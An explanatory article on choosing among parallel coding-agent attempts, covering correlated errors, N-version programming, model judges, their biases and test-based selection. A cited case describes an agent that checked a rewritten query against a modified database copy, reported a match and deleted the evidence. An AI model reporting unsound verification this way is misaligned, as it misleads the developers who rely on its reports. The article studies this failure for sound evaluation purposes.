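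Still, different models share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for the company, so the leading models of three companies may be less varied than hoped.

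*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Neither study tested code, where an attempt can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

### Why independently written programs fail together

In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the programs at once and takes the majority's output. The usual argument for its reliability assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, the best-known experiment on shared mistakes in code.

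Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the output with that of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

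Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when precision is limited. More than one overlooked a case when checking whether three points lie on a line. Each shared mistake that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

They suggested several explanations, two of which could apply equally to coding agents. Some parts of a problem may be so difficult that many programmers get them wrong. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. That would make best-of-N less effective, because attempts that have all passed a project's tests could have a larger proportion of their faults in common than they did before testing.

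Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem and that N-version programming might still be useful. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five tools, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent.

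The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. Programs in all three languages and from several tools contained this mistake, though the Codex programs that passed the initial tests never failed.

Switching tools made little difference to how often programs failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program, so the study can't show how much more alike several runs of one model would have been.

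Running three programs and taking the majority's output still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction probably came from outvoting one very bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. The median number of failures was zero for both single programs and groups of three.

### Giving the sub-agents different information

Some shared failures come from the material that all the programmers are given. The missile specification didn't make clear which of two equivalent ways to measure an angle a program should use. The two ways gave different answers in borderline cases because every program had to use a comparison function with limited precision, and some programs failed as a result. Adding more programmers or models doesn't remove an ambiguity in a specification they all read.

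An orchestrator can instead vary the information it gives each sub-agent. One could get measurements of how long each database query takes, another the users' complaints about the orders page, and a third only the request to make the page faster. Or the orchestrator could start one fork, which inherits the whole conversation, and two fresh sub-agents, which don't. If the conversation contains a wrong explanation of the delay, the fresh sub-agents won't inherit it unless the orchestrator repeats it in their assignments.

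Withholding information from some sub-agents only makes sense when it might mislead them or suggests one approach over another. Every sub-agent needs to know that warehouse staff work from the page, and withholding that from two of them would only make their attempts worse.

### Should the sub-agents share their findings?

Sub-agents can also exchange information while they work, which spreads good ideas but makes the attempts more alike. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off on 12 tasks that a program can score, including speeding up code for graphics processors, completing mathematical proofs and designing a stiff beam. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for six hours on one task and 12 hours on each of the others.

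Wang and colleagues compared up to 100 agents working alone, in teams of ten, or in one large team. They tested the large team on only four tasks. Each team member had its own workspace but could read and post to a shared forum, which attached each agent's best score so far to its posts. No agent had a role or gave orders. A team's score was its best member's score, and an automatic scorer picked the winner among the teams or lone agents.

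#### The formula for the best score

To explain their results, Wang and colleagues used a formula for the expected best of N separate scores:

> expected best ≈ mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve). When agents work in teams, N is the number of teams, so 100 agents in teams of ten give N = 10.

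In one task, agents write a program that classifies the nodes of a network, with a score from 0 to 100. Lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula gives 52.1 + 11.8 × 3.03, or about 88, for the best of 100. The measured value was 81.5. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the formula gives 79.0 + 8.5 × 2.15, or about 97, for the best of ten teams. The measured value was 95.1. The best team beat the best lone agent, even though there were only ten teams, because the teams' average was so much higher.

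Both predictions are too high because √(2 ln N) is an approximation that works best for large N. With three or four attempts it is far off, and one should use the exact multiplier instead:

| Attempts (N) | √(2 ln N) | Exact multiplier | Expected best of N lone agents on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 52.1 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 70.3 |
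| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 81.7 |

The table also shows that, with four attempts, raising the standard deviation by one point raises the expected best score by about one point, the same as raising the average by one point. If directives make the attempts more varied but push some sub-agents into a poor approach, the expected best score improves only if the standard deviation rises by at least about as much as the average falls.

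#### Lone agents, small teams and one large team

With 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the average gain across all 12 was 27%. Much of that gain came from the mathematical proofs task, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average gain is 12%.

With fewer agents, sharing helped less. One team of ten beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of the 12 tasks, with an average advantage of 10%, or 3% without the proofs. On the network task, teams of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, while the better of two lone agents averaged 57.6. A developer with three sub-agents is closer to this case than to the case with 100 agents. Teams also helped the stronger model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash less, doing better than lone agents on three of eight tasks, about the same on three and worse on two.

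A single team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten, by 8% to 30%, on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. On two of those tasks, it also scored below the best of 100 agents working alone. The evidence here is weaker because each task had only one or two runs, and the forum listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent hadn't read. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that a large team produces a single result, so there is nothing to choose from.

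Copying may be another reason. In one team of nine, after an agent found a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying spreads an improvement quickly in a small team, but in a very large one it can leave nearly everyone working on the same idea.

#### Teams with a manager

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. The managed teams did worse than both flat teams and lone agents at every budget. On a task about finding the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4. The average flat team scored 76.5, and the best of just ten lone agents scored 79.9.

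The manager did poorly even though its instructions told it to treat the team as "a portfolio of bets" and to start with genuinely different approaches. This result may not carry over to ordinary best-of-N runs, because the manager kept handing out new assignments for the whole run, and a worker without one had to wait. Wang and colleagues blame the poor results on this waiting and on having to pass every finding through the manager. Neither problem arises when the orchestrator assigns each approach once and the sub-agent works on it until it is done, as in an ordinary best-of-N run. The manager may also have chosen worse approaches than the workers would have chosen for themselves, which could happen with any orchestrator. The study doesn't separate these causes.

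#### What changes without an automatic scorer

The scorer always picked the winner, so the study does not test whether a model could have chosen well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best team without a scorer would be a separate problem. The scorer also made sharing safer, because on most of the tasks agents could have their work scored during the run and check whether an idea from the forum helped.

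On the orders page, sub-agents can measure the load time but not whether the list is fresh enough for the warehouse. If they shared a forum, the one using a cache would soon post a load time of 0.05 seconds. The others might then drop the index and the summary table and use a cache too, and the developer would get three patches that can all show a shipped order as unshipped. For a task like this, it is safer to keep the sub-agents apart until they finish.

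## How well does a model choose by reading the attempts?

Once the three sub-agents have finished the orders page, the orchestrator has three patches and no automatic scorer to rank them. The simplest way to choose is to have a judge, either the orchestrator itself or another model, read the attempts. The judge's choice depends first on what it is given to read.

### Reports, patches and trajectories

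A judge that reads the patch can find a mistake that the sub-agent's own report leaves out. But the patch doesn't show which checks the sub-agent ran or what it gave up on. The trajectory includes both, but they are hard to find among the file contents and terminal output.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where only the trajectory reveals the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In each of two attempts, the agent produced a faster query and reported that its output matched the original's. In one attempt, it had let the original query run for just over five minutes and then compared the two outputs directly.

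In the other, the agent interrupted the original query twice because it took too long. It then copied the database, added indexes to the copy and ran the original query there. It compared the result with the output of its new query on the unchanged database. The query returned only the first 500 rows, and the two databases could order tied rows differently, so a match didn't prove that the queries were equivalent. The agent then deleted the copy and both outputs. Its new query failed the benchmark's hidden test.

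A sub-agent could accurately report that the outputs matched in this comparison and still mislead the orchestrator. Reading the patch wouldn't help much either, since it contains one plausible query. A developer can reduce the risk by asking each sub-agent to list the exact command behind every test result and timing, and the database it used, though the sub-agent still decides what to include.

A judge can choose better from summaries of the trajectories than from the full text. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, had a model write a short structured summary of each trajectory, covering the agent's main hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures and leaving out material such as repeated terminal output. A judge then chose among 16 attempts using either the summaries or the full trajectories. The summaries led to better choices for both models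 tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The advantage was clearest in the final comparison, when the easier decisions were over and the choice depended on details.

A model wrote these summaries afterwards from the whole trajectory, and failures were among the things it had to record. The summaries therefore differ from the report that a sub-agent sends when it finishes. The result supports summarising each trajectory separately, but it provides little evidence about how far to trust the sub-agents' own reports. In Claude Code, an orchestrator could start a new sub-agent to summarise each trajectory, because the trajectories stay on disk. Even then, a summary of the failed database attempt is useful only if it mentions the indexed copy.

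A judge can also search the trajectories with tools instead of loading them all into its context. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a model that did this beat existing methods on average across six benchmarks and used no more compute than one extra attempt. But the benchmarks tested search and deep research, and the model could combine findings from several attempts, so the result may not carry over to choosing a single patch.

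### Ways to compare the attempts

The judge also needs a procedure, and the number of model calls varies a good deal:

| Procedure | What the judge does | Calls for N attempts | N = 3 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Decides whether each attempt is correct | N | 3 | 16 |
| Separate scores | Rates each attempt on a scale | N | 3 | 16 |
| One comparison | Reads all the attempts together and names the best | 1 | 1 | 1 |
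| Winner stays | Compares two attempts, then the winner with the next one | N − 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Knockout tournament | Compares attempts in pairs, then the winners with each other | N − 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Every pair | Compares each attempt with every other and counts the wins | N(N − 1)/2 | 3 | 120 |

A judge that gives yes/no verdicts might approve all three attempts to fix the slow page, since all three pass the tests, and someone would still have to choose among them. Separate scores have a similar problem, because two attempts can easily both get 4 out of 5. Comparing the index directly with the cache forces a choice, and it may also draw attention to their main difference, that only the cache can show old data.

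Some evidence suggests that a model chooses better by comparing attempts than by scoring each one separately. On SWE-bench Lite, Kwok and colleagues started from a model that solved 23.5% of the issues with one attempt. Choosing by separate scores raised this to 29.7%. An earlier method that compared attempts in pairs raised it to 31.0%, but used three times as many model calls.

Studies differ on whether it is best to compare all the attempts at once. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose among 16 summaries in one comparison, or in successive rounds with groups of eight, four or two. Groups of two gave the best results. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) tested several ways of checking and merging agents' results and found that methods that consider the whole list together did best. Neither result is strong evidence about how to compare three attempts, where the whole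 list is only one item longer than a pair.

With many attempts, the order of the comparisons affects the chance of choosing a correct one, even when the number of comparisons stays the same. Suppose only one of 16 attempts is correct, and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 77.5% of the time, about the accuracy that Kwok and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench. In a knockout tournament, the correct attempt has to win four comparisons in a row, which has a probability of 0.775⁴, or 36%. If the winner of each comparison instead faces the next attempt in line, a correct attempt that comes first has to win 15 in a row. Averaged over all starting positions, the correct attempt's chance is 21%. Choosing at random would find it 6% of the time. With four attempts, the two procedures are nearly equal, at 60% and 58%.

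These calculations assume that the judge's errors in different comparisons are independent, which they probably aren't. They also describe a hard case, in which only one attempt is correct, while on many tasks several are. But they show why a judge that is right in about three out of four comparisons can still fail to choose the only correct attempt.

### A tournament of summaries

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among 16 attempts. For each pair, the judge read the two summaries eight times, voting each time, and the attempt with more votes advanced. Each task therefore needed 120 judging calls for its 15 comparisons, plus 16 calls to write the summaries. More votes improved the choice, but the benefit began to level off at about eight votes per pair.

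Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 67.4% of SWE-bench Verified in an average attempt and 73.6% after the tournament. On Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 40.6% to 54.6%. Across the five models in the study, the average gain was 5 to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 to 12 on Terminal-Bench. Each model judged its own attempts, and no tests influenced the choice.

Kim and colleagues also used the summaries to start a second round of 16 attempts. Each new agent began in a fresh copy of the environment, with summaries from the first round in its instructions. They compared three ways of selecting these summaries on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that passed:

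| Summaries given to each new agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 69.9 | 72.7 |
| One from an earlier attempt | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| Four at random | 75.1 | 76.9 |
| Four that won their part of the tournament | 78.1 | 79.3 |

Giving the new agent one summary barely helped, perhaps because the agent mostly repeated the attempt that the summary described. With four summaries, it could compare different attempts. Attempts in the second round were also shorter. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 41 steps per attempt in the first round and 14 in the second.

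The complete method chooses four summaries, makes 16 new attempts and runs another tournament among those. It raised Opus from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.0% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench. But most of the gain may come from choosing among attempts. For Sonnet, the complete method reached 75.6% and 56.8%, only about two points more on each benchmark than a single tournament among the first 16 attempts. A user would pay for 16 more attempts, though shorter ones, to gain those two points.

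Bad summaries can also do harm. When none of the four chosen attempts was correct, Opus succeeded in 0.1% of its new attempts on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 99.2% when all four were correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the quality of the summaries drives the result, but the two figures exaggerate the effect, because tasks with four correct attempts are mostly easy and those with none are mostly hard. Still, the number of tasks on which all 16 attempts failed rose in the second round, so on some tasks agents that had occasionally succeeded on their own all failed after reading about earlier attempts. The opposite happened on a few others, including a Terminal-Bench task that Opus solved after all 16 of its first attempts had failed.

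### Recognising a correct attempt

The February 2026 study *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, in which every selection method fell short of pass@k, compared three of them. Li and colleagues had models give yes/no verdicts on their own attempts, compare them in pairs with the winner staying, or take the most common answer. Of the benchmark's 496 tasks, 130 were coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. (Taking the most common answer suits a question with a short answer better than a coding task, because two correct patches are seldom identical.)

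Li and colleagues calculated the yes/no results only over correct attempts, so those results show how often a model recognises a correct attempt, but not how often it approves a wrong one. A judge that said yes to everything would get a perfect score and be useless for choosing. The pairwise comparisons are closer to what a developer needs, because they measured whether the chosen attempt was correct.

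Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as an outside judge, to see whether a stronger model would close the gap. It generally judged attempts less well than the models that had produced them, and it rejected some correct work even when there was only one attempt to assess. They suggest that a model understands its own way of solving a problem better than an outsider does. The result would also fit if models are simply too lenient with their own work. They would then approve more of the correct attempts, and approving wrong ones as well wouldn't lower their score on this measure.

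### Finer scores, repeated scoring and separate criteria

Kwok and colleagues tried to make the judge more accurate without training it. Their method starts from the problem of ties. A standard judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench.

Before the model writes a score, it gives each possible score a probability. An ordinary judge writes down the most likely score and discards the rest. Suppose it gives the index a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and the cache a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. It will probably write 5 for both. If one averages the scores by probability instead, the index gets 4.9 and the cache 4.6. Kwok and colleagues use this average on a scale with 20 levels, repeat the scoring, and do it separately for several criteria:

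> R = (1 / CK) × Σ p(score) × score

The sum runs over C criteria, K repetitions and all possible scores, and p is the probability that the model gives that score in that reading. For coding agents, the three criteria were whether the attempt meets all the task's requirements, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper and weaker than the models whose work it assessed. On pairs of one successful and one failed attempt from Terminal-Bench, each of the three changes made it a little more accurate (random guessing would give 50%):

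| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 repetitions instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria together instead of any one alone | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

In the middle row, a single reading was right 74.7% of the time, and sixteen readings reached only 77.5%. If the errors were independent, a majority of 15 readings would be right about 98% of the time, so most of the errors must be ones that the judge repeats whenever it reads the same pair. Asking the orchestrator five times to choose a fix for the orders page will remove some random variation, but it won't help if the orchestrator consistently overlooks the stale list.

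When Kwok and colleagues used the full method to choose among complete attempts, it closed part of the gap to pass@k:

| | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Five by GPT-5.5 | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 |
| Average attempt | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Chosen attempt | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| At least one correct (pass@k) | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Share of the possible gain | 38% | 25% |

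Kwok and colleagues describe this as recovering a large portion of the available improvement, which seems generous. The gain on Terminal-Bench is about three of its 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the fairer comparison is with Opus alone, which solved 76.8%. Adding two more models and a judge raised that by 1.4 points, less than the smallest difference between repeated runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

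The method did much better in a test with 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task and a simpler agent program. An average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. When the judge compared every pair of attempts, which takes 190 comparisons per task, the attempt it chose succeeded 67.4% of the time. Kwok and colleagues also tried a shorter tournament, which first compares each attempt with two others, then picks leaders and compares the rest only with them. The chosen attempt succeeded 66.2% of the time with three leaders, which takes at most 74 comparisons, and 65.8% with one leader, which takes at most 39.

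With three attempts, the method can't save any comparisons because its first step already covers all three pairs. It needs many readings because each comparison is repeated. Kwok and colleagues normally used eight repetitions for each of the three criteria, or 24 readings per pair, so three attempts would need 72 readings.

Some leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, don't provide the probabilities of their scores, which is another obstacle for Claude Code and Codex users. Kwok and colleagues got around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. With one reading, this method was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores. Averaging 16 of GPT-5.5's scores gave 79.1%, so a user can get most of the benefit by asking repeatedly, at a higher cost.

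A finer score is useful only if it measures something relevant. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared two ways to choose among a search agent's attempts, a confidence score and a score for how well the retrieved documents supported the answer. The average attempt was right 59% of the time. Picking the most confident attempt gave 61.5% with four attempts and 60.7% with eight, although the share of questions with at least one correct attempt rose from 79.7% to 86.7%. Picking the best-supported attempt gave 67.4% with four and 69.3% with eight. Code may behave differently, but it seems sensible to ask a judge what in the trajectory supports each claim rather than how sure it is that the patch works.

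### Errors that a judge repeats

Researchers have documented several biases in model judges, but Kwok and colleagues say that earlier work was on isolated pieces of text, while their own is on long trajectories. For coding attempts, the evidence that the remedies below help a judge overall is stronger than the evidence that each one removes a particular bias.

#### The order of the attempts

A judge may prefer whichever attempt it reads first, or whichever it reads last. The simplest check is to ask about each pair twice and swap the order the second time. For the slow page, that takes six calls, and the verdicts might be these:

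| Pair | First order | Swapped order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and cache | Index (first) | Cache (first) | No reliable preference |
| Index and summary table | Index (first) | Index (second) | Index |
| Cache and summary table | Cache (first) | Cache (second) | Cache |

The judge picked both the index and the cache over the summary table, regardless of order. Between the index and the cache, it picked whichever came first both times, so its choices don't favor either one. If the orchestrator had asked only once, with the cache first, it would have reported the cache as the winner. Because it asked in both orders, it can report that the two attempts are tied and explain how they differ.

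Kwok and colleagues use a remedy that needs fewer calls. They arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each with the next, so that every attempt comes first once and second once. For the slow page, this means comparing index with cache, cache with summary table, and summary table with index, which takes three calls instead of six. If the judge gives a fixed advantage to the first position, each attempt gets it once, and none gains overall. However, the ring doesn't show which verdicts would have changed with the order, and it guarantees balance only in the first round of a longer tournament. Kwok and colleagues tested the ring together with the other improvements, so their results don't show how much it helped by itself.

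Neither remedy catches an error that doesn't depend on the order. If the judge picks the cache both times because it loads in 0.05 seconds, the cache passes the check even though its list is stale.

#### Length

A judge can mistake a long answer for a thorough one, and with coding agents this mistake would probably favour the wrong attempts. In the first round of the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 took an average of 34 steps in successful attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 59 in failed ones. Part of this difference arises because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. On Terminal-Bench, there was almost no difference.

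The obvious remedy is to give the judge a summary of every attempt, with similar lengths and the same headings. Kim and colleagues used compact, structured summaries like these, and they led to better choices than full trajectories did. But the summaries also removed a lot of irrelevant detail, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a preference for length was part of the problem. For the slow page, the summary table needs by far the largest patch. A judge should probably count that against it, because the team would have to maintain all that code.

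#### The model's own work

A model may also favour attempts it wrote itself. This matters most when several models compete, as in a Cursor run with Sonnet, GPT and Composer, where the orchestrator may use the same model as one of the competitors. If all the attempts come from the same model, favouring them all equally doesn't change their ranking, but it could still lead to a wrong attempt being accepted in a yes/no verdict.

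Two possible remedies are to remove the models' names from the attempts and to use a judge from another company. Removing the names may not be enough if a model can recognise its own style. The results for outside judges are mixed. One did worse in the study by Li and colleagues, while Gemini 2.5 Flash successfully chose among attempts by GPT-5.5 in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues. A test of this bias would need a judge to choose between its own attempt and an equally good one by another model, and neither study included that comparison.

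#### Convincing but false explanations

The database query from the beginning of this section is a good test of whether a judge accepts a false claim, because the failed attempt reported a successful check. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read both trajectories. Across 16 written analyses, it reliably detected that the agent had changed the copied database and so hadn't properly verified its query.

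But the judge treated the flaw as minor in its analyses, for example calling the correct attempt "slightly cleaner". When it scored both attempts from 1 to 5, it gave them the same score in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the correct one in the other 12. Breaking the ties at random would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times. When Kwok and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the correct attempt scored higher in 69 trials. Using 20 score levels instead of 5 raised that to 77.

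The written analysis may therefore be more useful to a developer than the score. An orchestrator that reports only "5 out of 5 for both" leaves out the one fact that distinguishes the attempts. A developer can prompt it to list every claim in a sub-agent's report that the trajectory doesn't support, and to treat those claims as unverified however well the sub-agent explains them. Even so, the final method preferred the wrong query in 23 of 100 trials. Running both queries on the original database would have taken a little over five minutes.

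## How much does running the code improve the choice?

Running an attempt shows what its code does on a particular input, whatever the sub-agent's summary claims. But a chooser learns something only from an input on which a wrong attempt goes wrong. The existing tests for the orders page contain no such input, so all three attempts pass. A test like this would catch the stale list:

> Create an order. Load the orders page. Mark the order as shipped. Load the page again. The order should now appear as shipped.

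A developer could take a few minutes to write a test input that exposes a problem, but only after thinking of the problem. A chooser that works without the developer has to find such inputs another way.

### Where the evidence comes from

The project's own test suite is the easiest evidence to get. It checks behaviour that should stay the same, so running it rules out attempts that break something else. It is little help in judging whether an attempt fixes a newly reported bug, because the suite was already passing while the bug was there.

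A model can use the bug report to write a test that reproduces the bug. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Agentless, a repair system from 2024, generated 40 patches per issue, ran the project's tests and its own reproducing tests on them, and took a majority vote. CodeMonkeys used the same kind of test a year later. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2026) points out that neither system checked whether its reproducing tests were any good.

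Differential testing runs two attempts on the same input and compares their outputs, so the chooser doesn't need a known answer. S*, a 2025 method for contest problems, has a model propose inputs that should make two programs produce different outputs, then runs both and uses the results to compare them. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work that chooses among candidate solutions by differential testing. On the orders page, loading the list, changing an order and reloading would make the index version and the cache version show different lists. Someone still has to decide which list is right, but that is far easier than deciding which patch is better. Some differences are harmless, such as tied rows in another order, and a mistake that all the attempts share produces no difference.

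A chooser can also look for agreement between programs and tests. CodeT, from 2022, has a model write many programs and tests, runs every program on every test, and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. Five programs that pass the same three tests score 15, while four that pass the same seven score 28, so CodeT prefers the second group. This works when correct programs agree and wrong ones fail in different ways. If the model overlooks the same case in its programs and its tests, CodeT chooses the wrong group.

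### Can a model write the missing test?

Ahmed and colleagues built e-Otter++, a system that writes one test to reproduce each issue. They tried it on 449 Python issues from SWE-bench Verified. They counted a test as a success if it failed on the old code and passed on the developer's fix, which the system never saw. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, the system succeeded on 63.0% of the issues.

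Failing on the old code is the easier requirement for a test to meet, because a broken test fails too. In one issue, the reporter illustrated a bug with NumPy, a numerical library that the project didn't install. A model copied the example into its test, which would then have failed even if the bug were fixed. To avoid this, e-Otter++ runs each test, asks a model whether it failed for the reason given in the bug report, and repairs the test up to ten times if not.

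The system writes ten tests per issue from different prompts, some of which reword the issue report or leave out its code. These prompts produced at least one good test more often than ten runs at a higher temperature did. To pick one test, the system runs all ten on five draft patches and favours those that fail on the old code and pass on at least one patch. Choosing tests this way raised the success rate from 47.4% to 63.0%, although nobody had checked that the draft patches were right.

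The tests did less well at filtering patches. Ahmed and colleagues applied them to the output of five systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The best system had solved 74.2% of the issues. The tests rejected 27.4% of its correct patches, and 78.8% of the patches they passed were correct. This means they also passed about 56% of its wrong patches.

With several attempts at the same task, rejecting one correct patch doesn't matter if another survives. But if a test passes only when the code behaves wrongly, every correct patch will fail it, so extra attempts don't help.

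### One pipeline from start to finish

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InfCode-C++*, combine most of these checks in a system for repairing C++ projects. It works in five steps:

1. One agent writes a reproducing test from the bug report and confirms that it fails on the current code.
2. A second agent finds the relevant code and writes ten patches.
3. A third agent, the selector, removes edits that change nothing, such as new comments or formatting, and merges patches that do the same thing in different words.
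4. The selector applies each remaining patch and runs the reproducing test, the project's own tests and some further tests that it writes itself. It discards any patch that fails.
5. If several patches survive, a model scores each one on how well it fits the report, how small it is, and whether it changes the code where the bug seemed to be. The highest score wins.

The paper's text describes the last step this way, but its pseudocode has no vote and takes the least complex surviving patch.

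Suppose this system made ten attempts at the orders page. Six added the same index, two added a cache, one built a summary table and one only tidied the code. The third step would leave the index, the cache and the summary table. A reproducing test written from the complaint "the page takes four seconds" would measure the load time, and all three patches would pass it (though the cache could fail if the test timed a load after the cached copy expired). The choice then depends on whether the selector also tests a reload after the data changes. If it does, the cache would be eliminated and the vote would probably go to the index, the smaller of the two remaining patches.

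Merging the six index patches also hides how many of the ten attempts chose an index. A majority vote like Agentless's would have counted all six. It isn't obvious whether merging or voting is better, because agents often agree on a mistake.

With GPT-5, Dong and colleagues' full system resolved 33 of 129 issues from five C++ libraries. Without the selector it resolved 29, a small difference. Without the agent that writes the reproducing test it resolved 26, but that agent's work also guides the writing of the patches, so this drop may not come from selection alone. Dong and colleagues don't report how often at least one of the ten patches was correct, so we can't tell how often the system had a correct patch but chose a wrong one.

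The system wrote a failing test for only 28.8% of the issues. Reports about C++ projects often leave out the build settings or the platform on which the bug appears, and an agent can't reproduce the bug without them. Ahmed and colleagues did better on Python, even though they also required the test to pass once the real fix was applied. Developers who plan to rely on generated tests should therefore first check how often an agent can reproduce bugs in their own project.

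### Why more attempts don't make up for weak tests

Suppose the tests pass every correct attempt, but also pass one wrong attempt in five. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, and f the share of wrong attempts that pass, here 0.2. A share p of all attempts are correct and pass. A share f(1 − p) are wrong and pass anyway. The probability that a passing attempt is correct is therefore:

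> p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 40% of attempts are correct (p = 0.4), the share of correct attempts among those that pass the tests is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.12), or 77%. If p = 0.05, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or 21%. A fifth of wrong attempts pass in both cases, but the harder task has 19 wrong attempts for every correct one, so almost four wrong attempts pass for each correct one.

Now let the chooser make k attempts and pick at random among those that pass. Write q for p + f(1 − p), the probability that an attempt passes. The chooser succeeds if at least one attempt passes and the one it picks is correct:

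> success rate = [1 − (1 − q)^k] × p / q

As k grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the success rate approaches its upper limit of p/q, which is the 77% or 21% from before.

| Attempts | Pass@k, p = 0.4 | Chosen attempt correct | Pass@k, p = 0.05 | Chosen attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 87% | 73% | 19% | 14% |
| 16 | 100% | 77% | 56% | 21% |
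| 100 | 100% | 77% | 99% | 21% |

In the bottom row, a hundred attempts at the hard task almost certainly include a correct one, but the chooser still delivers a wrong patch 79% of the time. With a single attempt, it would deliver a wrong patch 19% of the time and would usually deliver nothing, because the attempt would fail the tests. Extra attempts at a hard task can therefore leave the developer worse off if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

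Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument in a paper on the limits of resampling, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested it on two collections of short programming problems and found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. They conclude that no number of attempts lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. In the table, for example, a model with p = 0.05 never gets above 21%, while a model with p = 0.4 reaches 40% on its first try.

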